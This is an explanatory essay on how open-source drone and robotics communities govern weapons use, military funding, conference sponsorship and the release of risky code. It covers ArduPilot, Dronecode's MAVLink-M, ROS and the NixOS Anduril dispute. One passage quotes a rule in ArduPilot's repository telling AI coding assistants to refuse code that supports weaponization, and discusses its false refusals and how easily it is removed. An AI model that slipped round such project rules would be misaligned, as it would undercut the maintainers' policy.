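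Before they voted, ArduPilot's developers discussed this point on a call with up to 22 participants. The minutes record 35 minutes on the draft, longer than on any other item with a recorded end time. One entry is about preventing members from working on weaponized or crewed aircraft in their own consulting. Another records the question of how the autopilot would get better at flying people if nobody on the team could work on it. That objection also applies to weapons, because a ban keeps the most experienced developers away from the uses where a fault does the most harm. The developers kept both bans, and *Dev Call Jan 15, 2018 2300 UTC* (2018) records that the code passed, without giving the vote count.

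In December 2025, six months after Operation Spider's Web, the code of conduct on ArduPilot's site was still "Rev 1.0", dated 2 January 2018.

### How ArduPilot applies the rule

Anyone can report a breach by email. The team must review each complaint and keep the reporter's identity confidential, and maintainers who don't enforce the code in good faith can face consequences. There is no known public case of ArduPilot expelling a developer or rejecting a patch under the weapons rule. Some cases may have stayed private, and few people who work on weapons probably ask to join a team that forbids that work.

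The rule is easier to see in user support. In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer acknowledged that people use ArduPilot as a weapon in many conflicts. The developer wrote that all the team could do was "not supporting them and not advertise them". Another participant asked moderators to close the thread because people were listing ways to use ArduPilot as a weapons platform.

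Another user asked whether anyone was testing ArduPilot against jamming in Ukraine. Someone replied that the code of conduct and the divisive subject would discourage people from answering, then gave general advice about shielding the electronics. A developer added that the project would not discuss military matters. The advice the user did get would also have been useful to a hobbyist flying near a radio mast.

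ArduPilot's code also affects people it does not bind. In *Right firmware for torpedo*, a post on the forum of the underwater vehicle maker Blue Robotics, mertemin asked for advice on an "autonomous torpedo" with a rear propeller and four fins. The reply was that the company did not support weapon designs and that ArduPilot's code disallowed facilitating them. Many research submarines have the same shape, and the request did not mention explosives, so the word "torpedo" may have prompted the refusal. Someone who described the same vehicle as an ocean survey craft would probably have got an answer. A forum moderator who suspects a weapon could ask what the vehicle is for before refusing.

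ArduPilot screens companies more closely when they want personal help. Its partner companies get a private channel where paid support engineers answer questions and review flight logs. According to ArduPilot's description of the program, a company that wants to join must agree to the code and show that it complies, through its official website or "other verifiable means". A website is weak evidence, since a firm can advertise crop surveys there and sell to an army privately. But ArduPilot is right to check at this point, because private support is where the developers could help a weapons maker most.

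Related projects have copied the rule. The ArduPilot Methodic Configurator, a companion program for setting up vehicles, lists changing its code to support weaponization as unacceptable behavior.

### The rule for AI coding assistants

ArduPilot's repository now contains a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which commonly read such files when they start work on a project. The instructions tell them to "Never generate code that supports weaponization" and to refuse to help with a submission that violates the code of conduct. The person who submits the code must disclose the assistant's involvement, understand every line and take full responsibility for it, and may not answer a reviewer with "The AI wrote it."

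In *ArduPilot EU Dev Call 2026-08-05* (2026), a developer whose Claude allowance had run out learned that the project had unused ChatGPT seats.

The instruction to assistants is stricter than the rule for people because it leaves out the words "knowingly" and "intentionally". An assistant usually can't check what a user intends, so it has to judge from the request and the code. It may refuse an innocent developer who mentions a missile in passing, and help a dishonest one who calls the load a first-aid kit. Human reviewers still have to check what the finished code does.

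Since the file is in the repository, every new fork starts with a copy. An assistant may refuse some of the work when an engineer adapts a fork for a weapon, but the engineer can delete the file in a few seconds or write the code without an assistant.

### Why the rule does not reach users

The code of conduct applies only to people who take part in the project. Someone the developers exclude from the team keeps every right the GPL gives the public, and an arms maker that has never contacted them may use the autopilot if it follows the GPL.

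A company that sells hardware has more control because it deals with each customer. Holybro makes flight controllers that can run ArduPilot or PX4. Its *Code of Conduct* rules out sales for use in weapons or in any military drone, even an unarmed one used for mapping, which ArduPilot's developers could help with. Holybro can ask customers to acknowledge the restrictions before they pay, but a buyer it turns away can run the same free software on another maker's board.

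### Dronecode's military extension

MAVLink defines the messages that drones, ground stations and attached equipment send one another, such as a battery reading or an instruction to fly to a point. Developers can add a "dialect", an extra set of messages for a particular field. MAVLink-M (MAVLink-Military) is a dialect for military drones. Its messages have their own block of identification numbers, so civilian programs that don't use them still work unchanged.

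Lorenz Meier wrote the first draft. He created MAVLink and PX4, chairs the Dronecode Foundation and runs Auterion, a company that sells drone software to armed forces. The foundation's *MAVLink-M Work Group Announcement* (2026), published on 5 May, described the draft in general terms, such as coordinating several vehicles and checking who is authorized to give commands, and left the final scope to a working group. The group first met in Washington two days later, and the foundation then gave a more specific early scope list that included "targeting and engagement", the arming and safety of payloads, and remote control of payloads.

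The working group reviews and ratifies the specification, and it decides how to release new versions, retire old messages and review proposed changes. Every proposal must come with a working implementation. The foundation first reserved seats for its members, then opened the group to anyone from industry or government. Neither invitation mentions unaffiliated volunteers.

Military standards for MAVLink are older than this group. The RAS-Consortium's *RAS-A MAVLink Control Link IOP* (2023) sets out a profile of the protocol for military control links. An officer at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit first approved the profile in 2021, and the US armed services manage it. In contrast, a foundation that also serves farmers and surveyors has taken charge of MAVLink-M, a military standard that covers what the drone carries as well as how people control it.

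Companies were already adding their own extensions to MAVLink to meet military requirements. The Dronecode Foundation argues that without a common version, these extensions would become incompatible forks and every firm would repeat the same integration work. Auterion had extended the protocol internally for years, and Meier wanted to move that work to a shared, neutral home. The foundation had kept civilian MAVLink coherent for a decade and proposed to use the same model for the military extensions, with an open license and a neutral repository.

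Neutrality here means neutrality among vendors. The arrangement has a weakness in that respect, because Auterion's chief executive also chairs the foundation, and Auterion hosted and sponsored the group's first two events. After the first meeting, the draft was still in Auterion's own GitHub account. The participation of direct competitors is some evidence that they trust the process. Whether a civilian drone foundation should develop weapons standards at all is a separate question.

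### The July hackathon and what followed

In late July 2026 the working group met at Auterion's factory in Manassas, Virginia. Over two days, engineers from 14 companies connected flight controllers, payloads and ground stations using the latest draft, and on a third day they demonstrated the results in the field. They completed seven working integrations, according to the Dronecode Foundation's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026). Each was checked with a neutral test payload. IS4S, an engineering company that took part, also reports seven.

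The event showed that competing firms could make their equipment work together quickly from a shared specification. Companies with a stake in the standard gave the demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how the standard would perform in service. It also does not show that any army has adopted the standard.

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program supported the hackathon. In October 2026 DroneLife reported that the program planned to buy about 60,000 one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they strike, through a $450 million competition. The foundation calls MAVLink-M "dual-use by design" and mentions public safety as another application. Some of its messages may well suit a fire service, but given the program's support, weapons can hardly be a side use.

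The group said in July that it would soon lock the draft, then work out a neutral way to test whether different companies' products follow it. No ratified version is known. The foundation has continued to welcome defense companies. One participant, the Finnish supplier Artificer Group, became a member in August, as Dronecode Foundation's *Dronecode Welcomes Artificer Group as a Silver Member* (2026) announced.

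No public dissent from within Dronecode is known either. The foundation's accounts of the project are announcements and event reports, which rarely include objections, so contributors may have complained elsewhere or left quietly. The announcements mention no vote among the volunteers who work on PX4 or civilian MAVLink. ArduPilot's weapons rule came from its developers, whereas Dronecode's military project began with a draft from its chair. A contributor who gave code to PX4 for crop surveys may reasonably feel that the foundation changed its purpose without asking them.

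### What each rule changed

ArduPilot's rule keeps the team's own labor out of weapons and gives volunteers a ready answer when someone asks for help with one. It also denies arms makers help from the people who know the code best. Other companies pay for that help, so losing it is a disadvantage to an arms maker with a difficult fault. The disadvantage is limited because a consultant outside the project can take the job. The rule also did not prevent Ukraine from using ArduPilot in Operation Spider's Web.

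Some ArduPilot users think the rule does too little. One forum participant "always cringed" at the project's support for competitions in which drones drop bags of flour or fruit, because dropping a bomb requires the same calculation. Others think the rule misjudges who needs help. A participant in the same thread wrote that people have a right to freedom and sovereignty, and described armed drones protecting civilians. Someone else doubted that Russian users would struggle with the moral dilemma.

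The last criticism is the strongest. A voluntary rule restrains only those who respect it, so the team refuses a Ukrainian engineer who asks openly but may answer a Russian engineer who hides the purpose. Still, the rule gives Russia nothing that it withholds from Ukraine, because both can use the same published code. A developer who wants to help Ukraine has to leave the team or give up helping, which is a lot to ask of someone who joined years before the invasion.

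Dronecode's decision has the opposite effect. Its supporters see the work as part of defending their countries. Artificer's founder said, "We guard and arm the eastern border of NATO", and argued that open standards let allies' equipment work together. Another participant, Olaf Hichwa of the drone maker Neros, said connecting each new payload to each type of drone now takes weeks of custom engineering. If a shared standard removes most of that work, armies will get new weapons sooner and smaller companies will compete more easily.

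That success would make the foundation more responsible for the results. Under the distinctions drawn earlier, civilian MAVLink is a main component of many armed drones, while targeting messages are weapon-specific features. The foundation can answer that the companies would have built their extensions anyway, which is true. But it also argues that without a neutral steward those extensions would be slower, costlier and incompatible. The second argument weakens the first, because the more valuable the foundation's stewardship is to arms makers, the weaker the excuse that they could have managed without it.

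Whether that responsibility is a reason for blame depends on who uses the standard and how, which Dronecode can't control. Under an open license, a Russian factory may implement MAVLink-M as freely as a Finnish one, though the first versions will mostly benefit the companies that helped write it. Contributors may also worry about their own safety. OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) asks whether open-source developers will "become a military target in the future". The concern is more plausible for named engineers writing a targeting standard than for someone fixing a general library.

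Dronecode keeps its military messages separate from the civilian protocol, and the group that maintains them meets separately, so contributors can see which work is military and stay out of it. Volunteers would not have that choice in a project that merged the same features one at a time into its main code. This separation would be useful even to projects that disagree with Dronecode's overall approach.

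### Five requests

The table shows how each community's rules would most likely apply to the same five hypothetical requests. Neither community has published rulings on cases like these.

| Request | ArduPilot | Dronecode |
|---|---|---|
| A rescue team wants to release life jackets from a drone | Help, after asking what the drone will carry | Help |
| A survey company offers a change that makes the drone more resistant to jamming | Accept a general improvement, but don't tune it for a combat unit | Accept |
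| A filmmaker wants a drone to follow a moving object | Accept the following feature, but reject changes meant for striking the object | Accept, and send anything for military targeting to the MAVLink-M group |
| A payload maker proposes an "arming" message | Accept if it concerns the motors, reject if it concerns a warhead | Send a warhead message to the MAVLink-M group |
| An arms maker reports a fault in the altitude estimate | Fix it for everyone if the official version has it | Fix it, with the company's help if useful |

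ArduPilot's developers support search-and-rescue equipment, but one of them admitted in the forum thread that the border with weaponized versions "can be tight". The same code can release a life jacket or a grenade, so reviewers of a rescue request can't rely on the code alone and have to ask who wants the feature and what the drone will carry. If the answers make sense, they can help in public, where other users benefit and can notice anything odd. If the requester won't describe the load, reviewers have a reason to stop.

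Jamming resistance is a harder case because it helps both civilian and military users. Interference from a radio mast can bring down a civilian drone over a road. Armies also jam attack drones to protect people on the ground, so better resistance can help an attacker get through. ArduPilot's developers could merge an improvement that the survey company tested on its own flights, since that shows a real civilian need. Testing it against a particular army's jammers would be support for a combat unit, and if the unit is foreign, an American who gave it private help might also need a permit.

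A student in Google's Summer of Code program has already worked on a feature that lets ArduPilot follow moving objects. A camera drone has to keep a safe distance from its subject, so a contributor who removes that distance should explain why. Surveillance is a different problem because neither community's code of conduct has a rule on it. A project that wants one should ban covertly tracking people, since a ban on all following would also stop filmmakers.

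For the fourth request, maintainers first need to find out what "arming" means. Drone pilots use the word for allowing the motors to start, which every ordinary flight requires. For a warhead, it means making the explosive ready to detonate. ArduPilot's developers would have to refuse a message for arming a warhead, though the payload maker can fairly argue that a clear, well-tested message prevents accidents. Dronecode's group can weigh that argument on its merits, because it has already accepted that its members build weapons.

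MAVLink-M may also reach ArduPilot indirectly, because ArduPilot takes its MAVLink definitions from a separate upstream project. If Dronecode puts the military dialect there, a routine update could bring the new definitions into ArduPilot's repository without any of its developers having written them. Carrying unused definitions hardly counts as supporting weaponization, but writing code that acts on them would. ArduPilot's team would do well to adopt a rule on this before contributors start arguing about it.

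The arms maker's bug report exposes a conflict in ArduPilot's rules. The code of conduct treats knowingly designing weaponized systems as unacceptable behavior by a contributor, so the maintainers could ban the engineer who sent the report. Yet the project's description of its partners program promises to judge contributions on their technical merits, "wherever they come from". The sensible course is to treat the report as information about a fault. If the developers can reproduce the fault in the official version, they should fix it, because civilian drones use the same code. They can do that in public without accepting the company's logs or discussing its aircraft. If the fault appears only in the company's modified copy, ArduPilot's developers should leave it to the company. A PX4 maintainer is free to help with that copy too.

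## Deciding on military funding, partners and public pledges

A project loses little by refusing to help an arms maker privately, but it can lose far more by refusing military money, which may pay the people who maintain the software. For example, the US Defense Department paid for much of the early work on the robotics middleware ROS, when the project had few other backers.

### The Pentagon's part in founding Open Robotics

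ROS was developed at Willow Garage, a California robotics company. Around 2010 its developers discussed setting up a separate organization for ROS and Gazebo, a program that simulates robots, but they had no way to pay for one. In the 2018 ROSCon forum thread, Brian Gerkey described how the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, came to fund it. DARPA needed simulation software for a robotics contest, and the contract let the group leave Willow and start the Open Source Robotics Foundation (OSRF), also known as Open Robotics, in 2012. The contest paid for about ten people for more than three years.

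Willow began to close in early 2013. The foundation could hire the core ROS team only because it had a research grant, a third of it from the US Army and the rest from NASA and the National Science Foundation. The grant paid about four people for three years to maintain ROS and begin ROS 2.

Government money, mostly from the Defense Department, made up more than 85 percent of the foundation's funding in 2013 and less than 25 percent in 2017. Gerkey thought that without that money nobody would have taken over ROS and Gazebo. He was defending his own decisions, but the timing supports him, because the grant was in place just as Willow stopped paying.

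Even in 2018 he was reluctant to give up government funding. He wrote that companies usually wanted improvements that would help their next product, while government research programs left time for larger and riskier work, and that the Defense Department paid for most of those programs in the United States. He also directed readers to Ben Kuipers, a roboticist at the University of Michigan who refuses military funding.

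The foundation's main safeguard was to publish all the code and documentation that government agencies paid for. It therefore could not accept classified or export-controlled work, which Gerkey said excluded "pretty much anything related to weapons". Outsiders can check such a rule by looking for the code, but public code can still be useful in a weapon. To catch such cases, the foundation also considered each project's likely use and its sponsor's intent. Gerkey named none of the projects rejected under this second test, so outsiders could not tell how strict it was.

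The critic who thought that supporting ROS-Military meant taking one country's side wrote that the foundation could take all the Pentagon's money as long as it kept out of ROS-Military itself. Otherwise, the critic argued, any other sponsor would have to consider that it was helping an organization that helped the US military. This objection is about what the work is for, which a board can easily confuse with who pays for it. Judged by purpose, a disaster-robot simulator paid for by DARPA may be acceptable, while a targeting program written by unpaid volunteers would not be.

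### How ROS reaches armed vehicles

ROS-Military (ROS-M) is a US defense program for sharing robot software. In *ROS-Military*, Towler and Bries (2018) described its aim as a central registry of defense-related components, maintained by a community with common processes and standards. A team building a new military robot could start from those components instead of writing its own.

The Army's Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK) is a government-owned library of autonomous driving software. According to the U.S. Army's *Annually released, government-owned autonomous software plays key role in student competition*, RTK is based on ROS-M. Student teams have used it to keep a vehicle between chalk lines and steer around obstacles, and the Army has used it in projects as far along as the Robotic Combat Vehicle.

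Some of those vehicles carry weapons. *Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires* (Aliotta, 2021) reported that a version of RTK is at the core of a Marine Corps project for launching anti-ship weapons from the ground. MilitarySpot reports that vehicles in the second phase of the Robotic Combat Vehicle trials also ran RTK. *Army Robot Vehicles Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets* (Osborn) describes an Army experiment in which four converted M113 tracked vehicles scouted, called for artillery fire and destroyed targets when people told them to. This experiment is good evidence of what the Army wants armed robots to do, but weaker evidence that ROS code had any part in the shooting.

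ROS is a main component of these systems, and military engineers and contractors do the weapon-specific work. The Army has benefited from its funding. Its share of the 2013 grant helped start ROS 2, and Robotics & Automation News' *US DoD selects Stratom to migrate robotic systems from ROS-1 to ROS-2* reports that the Pentagon later chose a contractor, Stratom, to help move RTK to ROS 2. The foundation's openness rule ensured that everybody else received the same software, but it did not prevent the military from benefiting.

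### The 2022 open letter

On 6 October 2022, six organizations publicly pledged not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or their software for advanced robotics, and not to "support" anyone else in doing so. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) lists the six as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Unitree Robotics and Open Robotics. Open Robotics is the only one that mainly makes software.

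Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, said the company was worried about individuals making improvised weapons out of commercially available robots, and about losing the public's trust. In 2021 an art collective mounted a paintball gun on Spot, the company's four-legged robot. ZME Science reported that the signatories did not object to existing technologies that governments use to "defend themselves and uphold their laws", and that they had not yet worked out how to stop customers from arming the robots.

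In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, Open Robotics acknowledged that its permissive licenses made it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit how its free code is used. It promised not to use its expertise or labor for "directly assisting" people who build weaponized systems, and said this had been its policy from the start. The word "directly" makes this promise narrower than the joint letter's, which refers to "support".

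A ROS forum member argued in *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization* that signatories were already breaking the pledge. The post quotes an account of an Army infantry project that fitted four Spot robots with a sensor package running RTK Lite. It also cites the use of Clearpath's Husky and Warthog vehicles to develop software for the Robotic Combat Vehicle. The writer asked why people objected to a toy gun on a privately owned robot dog while companies supplied parts of a combat vehicle.

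The evidence supports the charge of military supply better than that of weaponization. A sensor package that helps a robot navigate is not a weapon, and the writer's only evidence that Open Robotics or Boston Dynamics had helped install it was a rhetorical question. The Clearpath example is more troubling, because work on its vehicles was meant to feed into a combat vehicle. The signatories did not define "support", so it is unclear whether selling a test vehicle counts. In Tobias's forum thread *MSCHF mounted a remote-control paintball gun to Spot*, another user said that buyers of a Husky sign no promise to avoid military use, though Clearpath may ask about their plans.

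Robots that look like Unitree's have since appeared with weapons. In 2023 US Marines tested a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher, and it resembled the company's Go1 model. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers with a rifle-carrying robot dog during an exercise with Cambodia, and observers identified it as Unitree's. The company has denied selling to the Chinese military. Both identifications rest largely on appearance, and the company's denial could still be true if the military bought through a reseller. Neither case proves that Unitree broke its promise, but together they show that a maker's promise about its own conduct does little to keep a cheap robot from being armed once it is on general sale.

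### The policy in force at the Open Source Robotics Alliance

OSRF set up the Open Source Robotics Alliance in 2024 to govern ROS and Gazebo with funding from its members. The alliance does not appear to have published its own weapons rule. The latest known statement is from 2022. Katherine Scott's post *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* still presented it under the heading of ethics on the foundation's site in April 2026.

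The promise now covers fewer people than it did when Open Robotics made it. Two months after the letter, Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought the foundation's commercial arm, where most of its engineers worked. A promise about the foundation's "expertise or labor" doesn't automatically bind staff at Intrinsic or at other companies whose employees maintain ROS.

Under the Open Source Robotics Alliance's *OSRA Program Charter* (2024), the foundation may end the membership of a company that breaches any applicable OSRF policy. If the board wrote a rule on weapons, companies that broke it could therefore lose their membership. The board would first have to decide whether selling unarmed robots to an army is a breach, because Clearpath was a silver member of the alliance in August 2026.

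### Anduril and the Nix conferences

Nix is a tool for building and installing software identically on every machine, and NixOS is a Linux system based on it. Neither is an AI or robotics project, but the defense company Anduril, which makes autonomous drones and interceptors, uses NixOS. Its attempts to sponsor the project's conference, NixCon, caused the kind of dispute that any project with military users could face.

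In the NixOS Foundation's (2023) account of the first attempt, Anduril became a sponsor in August 2023, after the volunteer organizers had considered the sponsorship and accepted a talk by an Anduril employee. The volunteers who ran the video stream decided not to distribute Anduril's talks. Three days before the event, the project's marketing team announced the sponsorship on social media, which is how many members first learned of it.

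The host, the Technical University of Darmstadt, has a civil clause, a commitment to peaceful research that some German universities have adopted. The university asked the organizers to complete paperwork within four hours. With 48 hours left and attendees already traveling, the organizers withdrew the sponsorship so that the event could go ahead. The foundation promised a sponsorship policy.

It had not adopted one when Anduril signed up as a gold sponsor of the 2024 North American conference. According to minutes quoted in *NixCon NA 2024 is getting sponsored by Anduril*, the board reasoned that the foundation "doesn't discriminate" and should go along with the local organizers. The board knew that the public doesn't distinguish the foundation from the conference. One member canceled a monthly donation.

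*An Open Letter* by NixOS Users Against MIC Sponsorship ("MIC" stands for military-industrial complex) drew 232 signatures. It asked the foundation to declare that it did not want the project used to advertise the arms industry. The signatories wanted employees of arms companies to remain welcome, and deliberately did not address whether the project should accept donations or code from those companies. NixOS Users For Western Military and Governments Support responded with its own *An Open Letter*, which argued the opposite.

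The organizers tried setting conditions on sponsorship, announcing in the forum thread *Should organizations relating to the defense sector being able to sponsor NixOS?* that there would be no promotional videos and no sponsor logos on screens during breaks. Even so, *A leadership crisis in the Nix community* (Alden, 2024) reports that Anduril lost its place as a sponsor in both years after pressure from the community.

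By April some contributors who ran the project's infrastructure were on strike, and nobody was volunteering to manage the next release. On 21 April an open letter called on Eelco Dolstra, who created Nix and chaired the foundation's board, to resign. It accused him of overruling other people's decisions, including an agreement to let the community veto sponsors, and complained about undisclosed interests. Graham Christensen, co-founder of Dolstra's company, Determinate Systems, was asked whether the company had ties to Anduril. He answered that non-disclosure agreements made such questions nearly impossible to answer.

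Alden counted 24 maintainers who had left, including Mario Rodas, who had contributed more than 250 packages. These departures can't all be attributed to Anduril, since the letter also covered code review, moderation and Dolstra's authority in general, and the moderators described "a deep structural and cultural issue involving many people". The sponsorship dispute brought those problems into the open and gave each side a reason to distrust the other's motives.

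Dolstra replied that developers should not judge which companies may take part. In *On community in Nix*, Dolstra (2024) wrote, "We should welcome all contributions that help the project grow and thrive," and added that this view would hold whatever part Determinate Systems played in the project. Soon afterwards, Dolstra left the board by mutual agreement. The NixOS Foundation promised to appoint an assembly to design a new community-run governance structure with power over sponsorship and conflicts of interest.

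### The sponsorship policy and its limits

The foundation had already adopted a sponsorship policy on 10 April. At the meeting that shaped it, some contributors wanted any team to be able to veto a sponsor, because a majority vote could override a large minority. Others feared that a veto would let one person decide everything. They compromised on requiring a strong majority, according to the minutes, *Sponsorship Policy Discussion, 2024-04-07* (2024).

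The NixOS Foundation's *Event Sponsorship Policy* creates a five-member committee, with two people representing the event's organizers and one each representing the board, the moderators and the marketing team. Members hear about a proposed sponsor at least two weeks before the event and get at least a week to object in writing. If they cannot agree, the sponsor needs four votes, so any two members can block it.

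The NixOS Foundation's event sponsorship policy does not ban defense companies. An objector must explain how the sponsorship would impede the NixOS mission, and contributors were still arguing about what that mission was. Someone who thinks weapons are wrong may struggle to put the objection in those terms. A critic in the thread *NixOS Foundation Event Sponsorship Policy* complained that the rules still did not exclude unpopular sponsors, and argued that rejecting one would hurt nobody.

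The policy also covered only events. By April 2025 the elected Nix Steering Committee had banned Anduril from recruiting on the project's forum, while the committee worked on a general rule that wouldn't single out one company. In August committee member Tom Bereknyei took a job leading Anduril's Nix team. He had told colleagues the week before, but they had no public register where he could record the job.

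The Nix Steering Committee's *Statement on a Steering Committee member joining Anduril* found that the member had done nothing wrong. It noted that members step aside from votes where they have a conflict of interest, and that a supermajority can expel a member for any reason. Participants in the later thread *Anduril's threat is existential* still disagreed about whether his seat on the committee associated the project with Anduril.

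### What a board can choose

The Pentagon paid for years of engineering on ROS that the public could use, while Anduril offered Nix about $5,000 for publicity. A board should therefore look at what the money buys before considering who is paying.

Accepting military funding makes most sense when it pays for general work that civilian users need and nobody else will fund. A veteran in the Nix discussion preferred defense companies that support free software to ones that "use but not give back". Another member wanted to divert military budgets toward technology with civilian uses. Both are good arguments for accepting a grant, but much weaker ones for displaying a sponsor's logo, which adds nothing to the software. A project that accepts should also expect the sponsor's needs to influence its plans, even if the contract doesn't require it. The Dronecode Foundation has gone well beyond accepting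 money by running a military working group.

**Accepting with conditions** lets a board take the useful part of an offer if the conditions address what people object to. Open Robotics' rule on publishing answered the fear of secret weapons work, but not the objection to partnering with one country's army. NixCon cut back advertising but kept Anduril on the list of sponsors, which was what people objected to. Some members would have accepted a donation with no publicity attached. A board can also cap the share of income that one funder provides.

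Suppose a robotics project has an income of $400,000 a year, and an army laboratory offers another $600,000 a year to improve driving on rough ground, which farmers and rescue teams also need. If the board accepted, the army would provide 60 percent of the project's income, and the project would have to lay off more than half of its staff if it lost the grant. Capping military funding at 25 percent of income would limit the grant to about $133,000, enough for perhaps one engineer. The board could accept that amount, publish all the code and refuse any later request to test it on a vehicle with a gun turret. The work would go more slowly, but the project could turn down such requests without risking most of its income.

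**Refusing** is easiest when the sum is small. One participant in the Nix sponsorship thread pointed out that people who had no objection to Anduril would lose almost nothing by turning down $5,000, and that some individual members had given more. It is harder to decide which companies to refuse. A member noted that Microsoft, Amazon and Google also work for armed forces, and many open-source projects could not do without them. A rule against companies whose main business is weapons would cover most cases, but not a large cloud company's military contracts. A rule about the purpose of the work would cover both kinds of company. Refusal also has little effect on the company, as someone on Anduril's side said: "We believe in what we're doing, and we'll keep using Nix to do it."

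**Disclosing** is compatible with every other choice. Open Robotics, whose openness had reassured several critics, displayed the logos of four defense agencies on its sponsors page. A board can publish the amount and purpose of the funding and any promises made in return, and keep a register of its members' employers. It should do this before it votes, because if somebody else finds these facts first, the board will appear to have hidden them. A board member whose agreement with a company forbids saying whether that company is a customer has a good reason to stay out of the vote.

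A public pledge needs tighter wording than an internal policy because it is a promise to people outside the project. It should define "support", state whom it binds and explain whether unarmed military work is allowed. Someone should also be responsible for investigating complaints. The 2022 letter was easy to sign and hard to break because it left most of this open.

### Signs that a rule is failing

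A board may not notice that its rule has stopped working until people leave. The two cases suggest several earlier signs:

- **The same case comes back.** Anduril's second sponsorship reached the Nix board within months of the first, and the promised policy still did not exist.
- **Decisions happen under a deadline.** The 2023 organizers had considered Anduril weeks earlier, but the decision that counted took place in the last two days.
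- **Other people pay for the decision.** Nix's moderators and marketing team handled most of the anger over a sponsor they hadn't chosen, and moderators were quitting almost as fast as the team could replace them.
- **The rule names a company.** A ban on Anduril's job advertisements is clear, but it doesn't tell the moderators what to do about the next arms maker.
- **Nobody can describe a refusal.** A funder-screening rule that has never excluded anyone may be working quietly, or it may be approving everything. Publishing anonymous summaries of rejected offers would settle the question.
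- **The project could not survive without one funder.** Open Robotics escaped this position in about four years by finding industry sponsors. A board whose military share is rising should ask which offers it could still afford to turn down.

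## Deciding whether to withhold, gate or withdraw code

Maintainers have the most control over code before they release it. They can leave a feature out, delay it or show it only to people they trust. Once the code is public, they can stop improving it and take down their own copy, but other people's copies remain. A project should assess a risky component before releasing it, although many don't discuss the risk until someone sends them a news story about misuse.

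### Scoring a component before release

Righetti and Boulanin propose that roboticists use the usual steps of risk management, which are to identify what could go wrong, judge how likely and harmful it would be, and choose a response. Likelihood depends partly on the work itself, and they consider research on drone swarms easier to misuse than research on surgical robots. It also depends on how the project distributes the work, because source code in a public repository is easier to adapt than a compiled library that exposes only a few functions. To judge severity, they ask whom the misuse would hurt, how often, over how large an area, and whether the harm would be direct or indirect.

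Their example matrix rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (low) | 2 (low) | 3 (medium) |
| 2 | 2 (low) | 4 (medium) | 6 (high) |
| 3 | 3 (medium) | 6 (high) | 9 (high) |

Suppose a drone project has two components ready to publish. One lets a drone navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with a stored map. It works well, has good documentation and would help attack drones fly through jamming, so misuse is very likely (3). It doesn't choose or strike a target, so the project rates the severity as 2, for a score of 6. The other is a student's program for coordinating a swarm, which has run only in simulation. An army would have to rebuild most of it, so the likelihood is 1. But a working version could direct dozens of drones at a town at once, so the project rates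 the severity as 3, for a score of 3.

The published matrix rates these two scores inconsistently. Its cells label 3 as medium and 6 as high, but in the bands printed below it, 3 is low, meaning it "may require no action", and 6 is in both the medium and the high band. Under the bands, the project could publish the swarm program unchanged, but under the cell labels it would need safeguards. The cell labels are better because they give each score only one rating. A project should settle which to use before it scores anything, or members will choose whichever reading suits the release they want.

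Righetti and Boulanin list four responses to a risk. A project can accept it and publish, avoid it by not publishing, mitigate it with safeguards, or transfer it by warning other roboticists or a government. "Transfer" is a misleading name, since maintainers who warn a government and then publish are still responsible for publishing.

The score measures only possible harm. Righetti and Boulanin want projects to weigh it against the benefits, such as the navigation component's use in rescue drones in deep valleys. They also want projects to involve people with different views and to be open about their reasons. The matrix also leaves out whether withholding the code would make misuse any harder. Publishing the navigation component adds little risk, despite its score of 6, if other open-source programs already navigate by camera. The swarm program's score of 3 may make publication look safer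 than it is if the program is the first of its kind.

### Publishing part of the work

Righetti and Boulanin think closing off robotics research indiscriminately would be "very damaging". They describe a range of options between fully open and fully closed, and some of these suit volunteers better than others.

The simplest option is to publish a version that does less. The drone project could release the part of the swarm program that prevents collisions and leave out the part that assigns drones to destinations. This needs no staff or monitoring, and nobody can copy the unreleased code. Other developers may write the missing part, but they will have to do the work themselves.

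In a staged release, a project publishes in steps and watches for misuse before each new one. Righetti and Boulanin cite OpenAI's language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as examples. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, and people could download and keep each one. It offered GPT-4 only as an online service, so it could cut off abusive customers. Like OpenAI with GPT-2, open-source maintainers can learn from the first stage but cannot take it back. Watching for misuse helps only if they have agreed beforehand what evidence would make them stop.

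Righetti and Boulanin suggest gating high-risk repositories. Users would confirm their identity through a trusted source and state what they want the material for, as customers of gene-synthesis companies already do. Gating takes effort, because somebody has to read the applications and decide whether plausible answers are true. It may also weaken the export-control exemption for published code.

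A single approved user can defeat a gate by sharing the files. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to the weights on a public message board. Gating is more useful for something that few people want and that approved users have reason to protect, such as a specialist dataset. It works poorly for a popular robotics library that thousands of automatic builds download every night.

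Righetti and Boulanin also propose a roadmap for the whole field, with four parts:

- **Education.** Robotics courses would teach students about misuse while they learn to design systems.
- **Risk assessment.** Funders could require it, and conferences and journals could reward it.
- **Moderating high-risk material.** Professional societies would agree on risk levels, which would determine when to screen a paper or gate a repository. A committee would record real cases of misuse.
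- **Red lines.** Roboticists would agree on uses they consider unacceptable and write them into terms of use.

Universities and professional societies would have to do most of this, and the risk levels do not exist yet. The proposed record of cases would be the most immediate help to maintainers, who now have to guess how likely misuse is. The suggested enforcement for red lines, such as denying updates to offenders, suits a company that sells robots to known customers, but an open-source project cannot deny one user an update that it publishes for everyone.

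### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

Joseph Redmon, who created the YOLO object detectors, had doubts about them before he stopped working on them. In *YOLOv3*, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) asked what people would do with such detectors and remarked that the military was one of the main funders of vision research. A footnote disclosed that the US Office of Naval Research and Google had funded their work. They released all the code and wrote that researchers should at least consider the harm their work might do and look for ways to reduce it.

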